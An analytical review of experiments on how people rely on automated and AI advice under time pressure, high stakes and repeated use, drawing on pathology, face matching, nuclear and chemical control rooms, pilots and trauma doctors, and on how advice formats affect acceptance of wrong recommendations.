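Suppose an expert first estimates 20% and the AI suggests 40%. Reliance is 0 if the expert's final answer is 20% and 1 if it is 40%. If the final answer is 30%, the expert has moved 10 points and remains 10 points from the advice, so reliance is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5.

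The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. In the example, the expert would finish at 29.6% without time pressure and 30.8% with it, so the effect is small.

The measure is also flawed because it ignores whether people move toward the advice or away from it. An expert who went from 20% to 10%, away from the AI's 40%, would still get a reliance score of 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25. If hurried experts simply gave more erratic answers, their scores could rise without any extra trust in the AI. But a second analysis that accounted for direction gave a similar result, with the weight of the AI's advice in the final estimate rising from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure.

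The researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the amount a common form of DNA sequencing requires, to count harmful reliance. For example, an expert who changed a correct estimate of 20% to 30% after wrong advice had crossed the threshold and could send an unsuitable sample for testing.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct judgements overturned after wrong advice** | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
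| **Average error in those cases** | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| **Average reliance** | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| **Average error in all estimates without AI** | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| **Average error in all estimates with AI** | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

The experts abandoned their own correct judgements in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%. This figure understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because in many of the 560 cases the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. If the AI had been wrong and the expert initially right in, say, 100 cases, the experts would have abandoned their judgement in 38% of them.

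Some experts might have changed their estimates after two weeks even without advice. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so it cannot show how many of the 38 reversals the AI caused.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but the errors in them were about eight points larger. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that greater reliance on the AI explains the increase. But each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The evidence for the rise in reliance is stronger.

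### More reliance without clearly more mistakes

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports a similar pattern in an online experiment with 129 people. Participants saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system and could change their own. The researchers told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

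People changed their answers in 17.7% of the two-second trials and 14.8% of the ten-second trials. Hurried participants gave worse first answers, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often and had more occasions to switch. The higher rate therefore does not prove that they trusted the system more.

The system's wrong advice reduced participants' accuracy by 44% in the two-second trials, 45% in the five-second trials and 31% in the ten-second trials. The differences were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

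People who are short of time can also be right to follow advice more readily. Suppose an aid is right 85% of the time, and a person with ample time is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, only the person is right in about 14% of cases and only the aid in about 4%, so when they disagree, the person should usually keep the first answer. If haste cuts the person's accuracy to 75%, those figures become about 11% and 21%, and the person should usually switch. The person will then accept more wrong advice but make fewer mistakes overall than by keeping the first answer.

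By this standard, participants in the face-matching experiment relied on the system too little. They averaged 65% on their own and 79% with advice, but would have scored 92% by copying every verdict. They needed to defer more often and also to recognise the few wrong verdicts, which is much harder than deferring more often.

### What might explain the different results

The difficulty of checking probably explains part of the conflict. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) found that hurrying people into following a reliable aid helped less when the targets were easy to find. People who can quickly see the answer have less to gain from advice. In the face-matching experiment, the photographs had disappeared by the time the advice came, so participants couldn't check them again. When the system was wrong, participants switched to its answer 33% of the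 time if they had been guessing, but only 7% of the time if they had felt sure.

But people also neglect easy checks when something else occupies them. Skitka's students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, and they had no less time than the students who did well without the aid. Researchers can record such neglect directly. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) made participants uncover each X-ray image with a mouse, so the researchers could see how much of it they inspected before deciding. In a medical search experiment that Hua and colleagues describe, people using an aid searched less of the image when they had less time.

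The timing of the advice may affect accuracy. In Rieger and Manzey's experiments, time pressure reduced accuracy among people who saw the advice first, but not among those who inspected the luggage before seeing it. However, the pathology experts and the face-matching participants also made their own judgements first, and their reliance on the advice still rose.

An aid's reliability seems to matter more to whether greater reliance helps than to whether it occurs. In Rice's drone experiment, the same increase in dependence was useful with a good aid and harmful with a poor one. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) likewise found that people looking for conflicts between aircraft did better than unaided people when their aid was right and worse when it was wrong.

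Expertise gives some protection against wrong advice. Among the pathologists, reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, from under five years to over 15. Only two of the 28 had less than five years, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. Expertise was not enough for the airline pilots, nearly all of whom accepted the false fire warning despite knowing how to check it.

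### Higher stakes and longer deliberation

Most people in these experiments lost nothing by being wrong, so real operators might be more careful. Johnson (2026) tested this in *Raising the Stakes* with 52 online participants, who diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of virtual creatures. An AI system gave the right diagnosis for 28 of the 40 pictures.

Johnson told 24 participants that the disease was mild and that they could earn a bonus of £1.50. The other 28 were told that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, but they had to be more accurate to keep the full amount. Everyone received £4.50 in the end. The higher-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis made with AI support but gave more wrong answers when the AI was wrong. The effect was small to medium, with a correlation of 0.27.

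That count includes pictures that a participant would have misdiagnosed without any advice. A stricter measure includes only cases where the participant was initially right and the AI was wrong. The typical participant kept the correct answer in 42% of these cases with low stakes and 33% with high stakes. This difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.054), and the uncertainty interval for the low-stakes figure was roughly 30% to 60%.

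With low stakes, taking one standard deviation longer roughly tripled the odds that a participant would keep a correct answer. High stakes multiplied this effect by 0.32, with an interval from about 0.13 to 0.78. Three times 0.32 is close to one, so extra time had almost no effect on the high-stakes group. Johnson describes this group as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but the estimates don't clearly show that extra time did harm.

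The two groups also rated the task equally important, so the larger bonus and the frightening description may not have made the stakes feel much higher. The demand for greater accuracy could have made participants doubt their own answers. The experiment gives reason to doubt that high stakes cure automation bias, but it is too small and artificial to show that they make it worse.

### Why repeated use changes the result

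Someone who has used an aid for a year may treat its advice differently from someone who started using it this morning. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of such aids and found that only 51 addressed this problem. They propose measuring several effects separately.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators without an aid make 80 correct decisions out of 100. On their first day with the aid, they make 90. After a year, they make only 85 because habituation has led them to stop checking its advice. If the aid then fails, they make 75, five fewer than operators who never had it, because their skills have decayed as Bainbridge described.

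Many trials switch the aid on and off at random from one decision to the next. If this affected people the same way as a year of constant use, such a trial would compare 85 correct decisions with 75 and show a gain of 10, although the true gain over never having the aid is 5. The trial would exaggerate the benefit because the aid has already changed the people making the unaided decisions. Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some people the aid throughout, giving others none, and starting or withdrawing it at different times for the rest.

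In Skitka's experiment with students, the aid failed 12 times in about 67 minutes of flying, or about once every five and a half minutes. An operator whose aid fails once in several years has much less reason to keep checking it, so the operator error rates found in the laboratory might be too low for very reliable automation. They might also be too high for trained staff who know the equipment well.

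### From single judgements to a running process

When a reactor crew stops a pump, the pressure and temperature respond, and the crew has to interpret new readings that its own action helped to cause. A pathologist reading tissue images does not have this problem, because the sample stays the same and a wrong answer has no effect on the next image. Most of these experiments also used deadlines only to limit how long people could look or answer, whereas in a real emergency the damage grows as people hesitate. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues came closer to these conditions in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, where they changed the time requirements towards the end of a continuing simulated mission.

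A running process gives operators more chances to notice a mistake. If each new reading gave them an independent chance, even operators who often accept wrong advice would usually catch the mistake soon. Someone with a 65% chance of accepting wrong advice each time would accept it six times in a row only about 8% of the time.

In Skitka's experiment, 23% of the students followed all six wrong instructions. Some evidently relied on the aid throughout, so each new instruction did not give them a fresh chance to catch a mistake. In a real emergency, the readings are also connected. A crew that has accepted a wrong explanation may use it to interpret the next reading, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they kept treating a high water level as proof that the reactor was full.

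## Experiments in simulated nuclear and chemical control rooms

A control-room simulator calculates how a plant would respond to each action, so researchers can watch people handle an emergency that changes as they work on it. At the Halden laboratory in Norway, licensed reactor crews have worked through simulated accidents, the longest lasting almost three hours. Researchers in Italy and Ireland tested more people, mostly students, in a simulated chemical plant and gave some of them an AI adviser.

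### Making automation visible

Nuclear plants contain many small automatic devices whose effects operators see only indirectly. For example, an interlock keeps a valve shut until certain conditions hold, so an operator who presses the button to open it may see nothing happen and not know why. Designers can reduce such surprises through transparency, which means showing operators what the automation is doing, why, and within what limits.

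Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested whether making automation more transparent helps operators. They ran three experiments with licensed crews on full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole nuclear plant. In the first two, displays showed how the interlocks, controllers, protection systems and automatic programs that run individual pieces of equipment were working, and crews benefited as expected. In the third, automation carried out the steps of the operating procedures and separate displays presented it as an agent with its own activities, but the benefits did not reappear.

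An operator may need only one fact to understand an interlock, such as which condition is still unmet. To supervise automated procedures, the operator has to follow a sequence of actions and judge whether the whole plan still suits the plant, and a list of completed steps isn't enough for that judgment. Crews also know their procedures well, so they may have learned little from a display of the steps, and a separate screen may have distracted them from the plant's readings. The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the third differed from the first two in both the automation and how the displays presented it.

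Other research suggests that transparency may not always help people work with agents. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of a US military model for explaining what agents are doing. People performed better with more explanation in some experiments but not in others, and the results were hard to compare because designers had interpreted the model so differently.

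Skraaning and colleagues also warn that "transparency" has an opposite meaning in fields such as computer networking, where it describes technology that works so smoothly that users don't notice it. By that definition, MCAS on the 737 MAX was transparent, and they argue that Boeing intended it to be. A manufacturer that promises transparent automation could therefore mean either that operators will see how it works or that they won't notice it.

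### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Bainbridge expected people to be worse at taking over when automation normally does the work. Onnasch and colleagues examined this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They concluded that as automation takes on more of a task, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people do worse when the automation fails. People also lose situation awareness, which is their understanding of what state the process is in, what that state means and where the process is heading.

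Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that most of the evidence came from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments included participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning compare those four with their own study of licensed nuclear operators, who worked with four levels of procedure automation.

| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after automation fails | Situation awareness |
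|---|---|---|---|
| Military staff working outside their expertise | −0.82 | No result | 0 |
| Active-duty military staff | 0 | No result | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | No result | No result |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | No result | 1 |

The numbers are rank correlations. A value of 1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no trend. The correlations do not measure the size of a change, so an experiment that compared only two levels of automation would score 1 for any statistically significant improvement, however small.

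For the nuclear operators, the researchers also reported a measure of size, a partial eta squared of 0.30. The formula is

partial η² = *SS*<sub>effect</sub> / (*SS*<sub>effect</sub> + *SS*<sub>error</sub>)

where *SS*<sub>effect</sub> is the variation associated with the level of automation and *SS*<sub>error</sub> is the variation that the analysis cannot explain. Automation therefore accounted for 30% of the two combined, which is a large effect. Perhaps crews had more time to watch the plant when they did not have to carry out each step themselves.

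This result is good evidence against a general rule that more automation reduces situation awareness. It is much weaker evidence about takeovers, because the critics list no result for how the nuclear operators performed after the automation failed. The only such result in the table is for the air traffic controllers, and it shows no effect. Better awareness should help a crew take over, but a short experiment cannot reproduce the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

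The meta-analysis therefore remains the broader evidence on failures, but its conclusions may not apply to trained crews in complex plants. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that its findings support predictions for simple work.

They also doubt the value of ranking automation by level at all. David Kaber, whose defence of such rankings prompted their critique, acknowledged that experiments had given conflicting results. He argued that designers still find the levels useful, that more detailed levels might predict performance better, and that researchers should not abandon the idea without a replacement. The critics reply that 65 years of poor predictions suggest the concept is faulty and that more detail won't fix it.

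Several airlines reached a similar view from experience. They had taught pilots a fixed ranking of automation levels, then dropped it because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit a ranking. A nuclear plant has far more automatic devices, so the critics have a good case that "more automation" is too vague to guide a design. Designers would still need to know whether a crew could cope when a particular combination failed.

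Skraaning's 2024 presentation, *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, describes new Halden experiments in which operators work alone on a small-reactor simulator. Some of the failures occur even though the automation is not broken. An automatic system may continue its task without detecting a fault in the plant, mask that fault from the operator, or work against another automatic system.

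### Crews that go beyond their procedures

Emergency procedures, including the conditions for ending safety injection, reduce the need for a crew to diagnose an accident. People in the industry disagree about what to do when events don't match the procedures. Some think the procedures should cover every case. Others accept gaps but still want strict compliance, because improvisation might damage the core. A third group thinks operators must understand each procedure's purpose and adapt it.

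In *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*, Massaiu (2016) compared these views with three Halden studies. In the first, 14 Swedish crews faced a broken steam generator tube without the usual radiation alarm. The scenario resembled a 1993 event at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where the radiation monitors were not in alarm when the crew reached the steps that relied on them. Nine crews used their own knowledge to enter the right procedure. Across this scenario and another with misleading water levels, most crews that acted on their own knowledge succeeded, while crews that followed the procedures literally tended to run out of time.

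The second study involved five American crews from three plants. In one scenario, reactor coolant leaked outside the containment building at a place the crews could not isolate by following the procedures. In another, the steam generators stopped removing heat, so the crews had to cool the reactor with injection pumps. Crews 3 and 4 followed the procedures most strictly.

| | Crew 1 | Crew 2 | Crew 3 | Crew 4 | Crew 5 |
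|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extra steps taken in the leak scenario, out of 13 listed** | 12 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| **Minutes of cooling with injection pumps** | 57 | 96 | 137 | 118 | 73 |
| **Problems from backup water tanks emptying into the reactor** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Excessive cooling that threatened the reactor vessel** | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

How strictly crews followed procedures also affected how readily they overrode automation. As crews tried to lower the pressure, electric heaters in the pressurizer started automatically and worked against them. One crew searched the procedures for permission to switch the heaters off, whereas crews from other plants switched them off without hesitation. Another crew sent someone to measure radiation in the steam generators' sampling lines but did not open the valves that would let water reach the lines. The crew was waiting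 for the procedure to call for opening them, then forgot, and missed a chance to correct its diagnosis.

In the third study, researchers counted every time one of six Swedish crews decided to do something that the current procedure step did not call for. About 60% of these decisions benefited the plant. Crews that performed better overall did not make more such decisions, but theirs succeeded more often. The researchers attributed the bad decisions to gaps in engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in accidents.

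### How far the procedure findings can be trusted

With only five crews, there would be a one in ten chance that the two strictest crews would also be the two that took longest to finish cooling with the injection pumps, even if strictness had no effect. Some crews may also have been strict because they were already struggling, since Massaiu notes that less proficient crews tend to follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them.

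The choice of scenarios matters even more. The researchers designed the American crews' scenarios so that following the procedures literally would cause trouble, and the strict crews did have trouble. Andersen, Kozin and Maier later reanalysed recordings of these crews in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (2018). They explain that the best performance in the coolant-leak scenario included looking for leaks even though the procedures did not require it. A crew that did only what the procedures required therefore could not have earned the best rating.

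The simulator also represented a Swedish plant that the American crews did not normally run. They had some training on it, but uncertainty about the unfamiliar equipment may have made some crews stick to the text. Andersen and colleagues also found signs of the opposite problem, in which operators wrongly assumed that their knowledge of their own plants would apply. They found confirmation bias too, the tendency to seek and believe evidence for an existing view. A single expert, an experienced operator and trainer, provided the study's performance scores.

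The 60% figure has a different weakness in that it ignores how much each decision helped or harmed. If the other 40% all did harm, the decisions would reduce safety overall whenever the average harm exceeded 1.5 times the average benefit. A single harmful decision, such as cutting back injection at Three Mile Island, could outweigh many small improvements.

But many of the extra steps carried little risk. Six of the 13 in the leak scenario involved only gathering or discussing information, such as sending someone to inspect the area. The studies therefore give good support for letting crews look beyond the procedure when readings don't fit, but much weaker support for letting them break a written rule about when to stop a safety system.

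The Halden experiments support training crews for the later stages of an accident. Simulator sessions often end after about an hour, while the procedures still give detailed instructions. In the Halden scenarios, crews had to interpret more for themselves as time went on, and crews that followed the procedures strictly then had more trouble.

After Three Mile Island, American plants added a shift technical advisor to give crews an independent opinion. According to Massaiu, in an emergency these advisors often do more to help crews follow the procedures than to analyse the situation independently. Similarly, Skitka found that pairs of students watching the same instruments caught no more mistakes than students working alone.

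### A simulated chemical plant with an AI adviser

In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 volunteers ran a simulated chemical plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. They were divided into four equal groups and ran the plant from three screens. Their average age was 25, and most were engineering students.

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
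|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Each participant handled three faults in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the controller that keeps nitrogen flowing into a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the flow by hand before the pressure fell too far. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself failed, and the participant had to switch to a backup and slow a pump while the backup started. In the third, a cooling fault required a repair outside the control room, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime.

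As expected, participants with coloured alarms rated the display much higher for helping them tell priorities apart than those with white alarms, which did not show priorities. In the first scenario, average ratings were 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5 with coloured alarms and 2.8 with white alarms. Ratings of paper and on-screen procedures did not differ significantly when both groups had coloured alarms. These ratings are opinions, so they don't show which format helped people run the plant.

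### How the adviser forms a recommendation

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, describe how the adviser works. It first looks for readings that are unlikely to occur together, using a network of probabilities based largely on the plant's physical equations. For readings *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, it calculates

conflict = log [ *P*(*e*₁) × *P*(*e*₂) × … / *P*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …) ]

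The top of the fraction is how often the readings would coincide if they were unrelated, and the bottom is how often the model expects them to coincide. A result above zero suggests that something is wrong.

In an invented example, automatic control is on 90% of the time and nitrogen flow is low 10% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 9% of the time, but in the model they coincide only 1% of the time because automatic control normally keeps the flow up. The ratio is 9 and its natural logarithm is about 2.2, so the adviser detects a conflict.

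The adviser then tests possible faults. If a control valve failure has a probability of 1%, and the failure and both readings occur together 0.9% of the time, the new ratio is 0.09% divided by 0.9%, or 0.1, and its logarithm is about −2.3. The failed valve accounts for the conflict, so the adviser adopts it as the diagnosis.

To choose an action, the adviser forecasts the plant's condition minute by minute for the next ten minutes. It assigns costs to the possible outcomes, such as about $1 million for a tank explosion, and calculates the expected value of each action *a*:

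*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*h* | *e*) × *U*(*a*, *h*)

Here *h* is a possible outcome, *e* is the evidence and *U* is the value of that outcome, with costs counted as negative. The adviser recommends the action with the highest total. In the first scenario, it recommended switching the nitrogen valve to manual and setting a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour.

A second program chooses an exact number within that range. It learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), losing points when it let the process stray from its target. In this case, it chose 5.6 cubic metres an hour. If its number had been outside the range, the adviser would have displayed only the range. The participant saw the suspected fault, its possible consequences and a short list of steps, and then decided what to do.

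### Faster first actions

The main comparison is between the two groups with on-screen procedures, one with the AI and one without. Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured how long 21 people in each group took to make the first required change, such as switching the nitrogen valve from automatic to manual.

| Fault | Average without AI | Average with AI | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
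| Nitrogen controller | 276 seconds | 107 seconds | 1.7 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds | 2.5 |
| Cooling | 190 seconds | 117 seconds | 0.8 (not statistically significant) |

The first two differences are very large, but part of the gain may come from earlier warning rather than better advice, because the adviser could report a fault before an alarm sounded. An ordinary early alarm might have achieved some of the same gain.

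The benefit was less clear by the end of the scenarios. The AI group had better overall performance ratings for the two nitrogen faults, but the groups did not differ on the cooling fault. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) found that serious consequences, such as a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor, were about equally common with and without the AI.

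The evidence on workload is also mixed. People with the AI reported less frustration, but their total workload scores did not differ significantly. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up analysis of 41 participants, found that those with the AI had significantly smaller pupils (*p* = 0.0029, partial eta squared of about 0.10), which the researchers interpreted as a sign of less mental effort. But the analysis treated repeated measurements from the same person as if they came from different people, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance showed no significant effect.

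### Whether situation awareness rose or fell

Published accounts of the experiment differ on whether situation awareness rose or fell with the AI. Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that it fell. Abbas and colleagues state that it rose in their abstract and conclusion, but that it fell in their comparison of the groups and their discussion.

Mietkiewicz's team measured situation awareness in two ways. One was a questionnaire called SART, in which participants rated their understanding of the situation (*U*), the demands it made on them (*D*) and the attention they had to spare (*S*) after each scenario. The score is *U* − (*D* − *S*). The team found no significant difference between the groups on any SART item. Self-ratings are a weak test, because people who have missed something important may not realise it.

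In the other method, SPAM, researchers asked questions during the scenario and scored the spoken answers from 1 to 5. The AI group's overall score was significantly lower, which is the main evidence that the AI reduced awareness.

The two groups answered somewhat different questions, though. Amazu and colleagues report that for the first question, people without the AI explained which alarm needed checking first, while the AI group said what the adviser was about. For the second, people without the AI explained why an alarm had gone off and what they planned to do, while the AI group described the suggestion and whether it was clear. Only the third question, about what would change in the plant after the participant's action, was the same for both groups.

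Different wording might explain the AI group's lower score on the first question, but the group also scored significantly lower at the intervention stage, which appears to correspond to the third question, which was the same for both groups. The gap on the second question, which was also worded differently, was not significant. The scorers probably knew who had the AI, and this might have influenced them. Even so, a fall in awareness is the better-supported conclusion, at least for the ability to predict what the plant would do next.

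The claim that the AI raised awareness is harder to support. Abbas and colleagues base it partly on the SART questionnaire, but the AI group had the lower SART score in their own comparison. They did find that, within the AI group, people who followed the advice more closely had higher SPAM scores. Everyone in that comparison had an AI, so it cannot show whether having one raises awareness. The result may also reflect the questions, since people who paid attention to the adviser would find questions about it easier to answer. It is also not among the correlations that the researchers describe as significant after correcting for the large number of comparisons.

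### Why the test did not measure overrides of the AI

Participants had to override a failed automatic controller by switching the nitrogen valve to manual, and they did so sooner with the AI's help. The researchers did not plant any wrong advice, so it is unknown whether participants would have overridden the AI when it was wrong. The researchers treated the control settings the AI advised as ideal and counted any departure from them as human error, so a participant with a good reason to choose another setting would have scored worse.

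The adviser made some poor first suggestions. When the nitrogen supply failed, it wrongly identified the control valve as the cause, then corrected the diagnosis when it checked again ten seconds later. During the cooling fault, its first remedy did not work, so it advised the participant to call a supervisor. Trying that remedy was part of the expected response, and the published measures do not distinguish people who doubted a first suggestion from people who were simply slow. The results therefore cannot show how often people would accept wrong advice that the adviser did not correct.

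The adviser's built-in check would not catch every such error. It rejects an exact setting outside the recommended range, but the range and the diagnosis come from the same model of the plant. If a faulty sensor led that model to the wrong diagnosis, a harmful setting could still pass the check.

Abbas and colleagues also propose adding a program that predicts when an operator is about to fail, so that the system could ask permission to take over. Their program identified failures in the cooling scenario with 95.8% accuracy from plant data and the participant's actions. They worked out which of its internal states indicated failure by comparing its output with the record of which participants had failed, so it needs testing on new people. It also needs testing with wrong AI advice, because it might mistake an operator who rightly rejects that advice for one who is losing control.

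A better experiment would include a few scenarios in which a false reading misleads the adviser while other instruments show the plant's true state. Researchers would have to record how often people reject the wrong advice and how often they reject good advice.

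## Experiments comparing commands, status information and reasons

The chemical-plant experiment included no deliberately wrong advice. Other experiments have included some, and varied whether the advice appeared as an order, as a description of the situation or with reasons attached. A useful format would help people reject bad advice without making them reject good advice or decide too late. No format has clearly done this, partly because few experiments measured all of these effects together.

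### One alarm in six formats

In an invented example, a short line joins two substations, Alder and Birch, so their voltages normally stay within 3 kV of each other. The true voltage at both is about 408 kV, but a faulty sensor at Alder shows 431 kV and rising. An AI adviser treats this reading as correct and concludes that the operator should connect a shunt reactor, which would lower a voltage that is already normal. It could present this advice in any of six formats.

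| Format | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| **Command** | Connect reactor 2 at Alder now. |
| **Status** | Alder 431 kV, rising. Birch 408 kV, steady. |
| **Confidence** | Connect reactor 2 at Alder. Probability that this is needed: 85%. |
| **Reasons** | Connect reactor 2 at Alder, because the Alder sensor reads 431 kV and the limit is 435 kV. |
| **Predicted consequence** | With reactor 2 connected, Alder will fall to 423 kV within a minute. Without it, Alder will pass 435 kV in two minutes. |
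| **Commit-first** | Alder 431 kV, Birch 408 kV. Choose whether to connect a reactor. The adviser's recommendation will appear after you choose. |

The status display exposes the error only because it includes Birch. If the designers had left Birch out, the operator would see an alarming number and no sign of a fault. A display's contents can therefore matter as much as its format.

### Measuring both kinds of mistake

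When people become more accurate with an adviser, they may have learned to judge its advice, or they may simply be copying an adviser that is usually right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to tell these apart. Just under half used a pair of measures that compare a person's first answer with the final one:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

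relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Someone who never changes an answer scores 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, while someone who copies every recommendation scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. A good format would raise one score without lowering the other. Most of the studies tested novices, so the results may not apply to trained operators.

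### Pilots told where the ice was or what to do

Ice can stall an aircraft's wings or its horizontal stabilizer, also called the tailplane. Pilots recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power. The usual response to a tailplane stall is to raise the nose and retract the flaps, so a pilot who confuses the two can worsen the stall.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 commercial pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display recommending a response. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) report in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, which Sarter co-wrote, that 16 of the approaches involved ice and that the aid was right 70% of the time. The simulator reproduced the shaking that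 pilots feel in an iced aircraft.

Both displays helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong. Bragg and colleagues report a stall rate of 30% without the aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information, but do not separate the rates by display. If the aid is right with probability *r*, the expected stall rate is

*r* × 18% + (1 − *r*) × 89%

At 70% reliability this comes to about 39%, which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the unaided pilots. The threshold may be even higher, because pilots who trust a more reliable aid might check it less.

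Wrong information did more harm through the command display than through the status display, and more in unfamiliar icing conditions than in familiar ones. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the wings still has to work out what to do, and may notice that the aircraft is not behaving as if it had ice on them. An instruction to lower the nose lets the pilot skip that step.

Pilots also have few other ways to check. In a survey for the same research programme, 93% of 386 airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots cannot always see every surface, and the tailplane is especially hard to see.

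Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But Bragg and colleagues thought a command display might be better for an urgent problem such as a stall, even if it sometimes led to the wrong action. They preferred a status display when a wrong action would be very harmful or the pilot had more time.

A stall during an approach is both urgent and dangerous, so designers cannot choose a display from this advice alone. They would need to know how many seconds a command saves and how often it will be wrong. The choice was easier for TCAS because pilots responding to its alerts have little else to consult.

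### How a suggested route affects the search for others

A recommendation can influence people even when they consider alternatives. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights around storms. Ten sketched their own routes on a map while a computer calculated fuel use and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route at the start of each case.

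In one case, the computer suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms because it treated the weather forecast as certain. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received the suggestion chose that route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a suggestion and one of the ten who only sketched routes.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports the same experiment and describes one design as causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. But this compares only four pilots with one. If five of those 20 pilots would have accepted the plan with either design, random assignment alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 30% of the time.

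The evidence that pilots benefited from good suggestions is stronger. In another case, all ten pilots with automatic suggestions took the better route, north of the storm. Four of the ten who only sketched went south into headwinds, and that route used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots who only sketched had not looked at the winds.

Layton and colleagues found some evidence that suggestions narrowed pilots' search for routes. In the first case, four of the ten pilots in the sketching group worked out routes on both sides of the storm, but none of the other 20 did. Sketching a route one leg at a time also made pilots look closely at where it passed the storm, and many of them left more room around it.

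But when the suggestion was poor, nine of the ten pilots who received it automatically worked out other kinds of route, more than in either of the other groups. Several examined a western route, rejected it because of forecast turbulence and went back to the computer's suggestion without examining that route's risks as carefully. One of them later said he preferred the western route. The pilots had about an hour and a half for four cases, so they were not simply short of time.

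This suggests that a planning display should apply the same criteria to the recommended plan and its alternatives. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, which also includes results for 27 airline dispatchers, reports that an early recommendation affected both how people assessed the situation and which plan they chose.

### Doctors deciding against a clock

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, compared information with recommendations under a deadline. They asked 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other medical providers to judge 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. In each case, participants heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery.

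Participants had no support in three cases. In three others, a display collected the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also gave recommendations and risk predictions once the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
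| Information and recommendations against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information alone against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the difference between recommendations and no support was statistically significant. In raw terms, about 65% of decisions were right with recommendations and about 56% without support. The intervals for the other comparisons are wide, so the experiment does not show that information alone was useless or that the two AI displays were equally good. Neither display made people slower.

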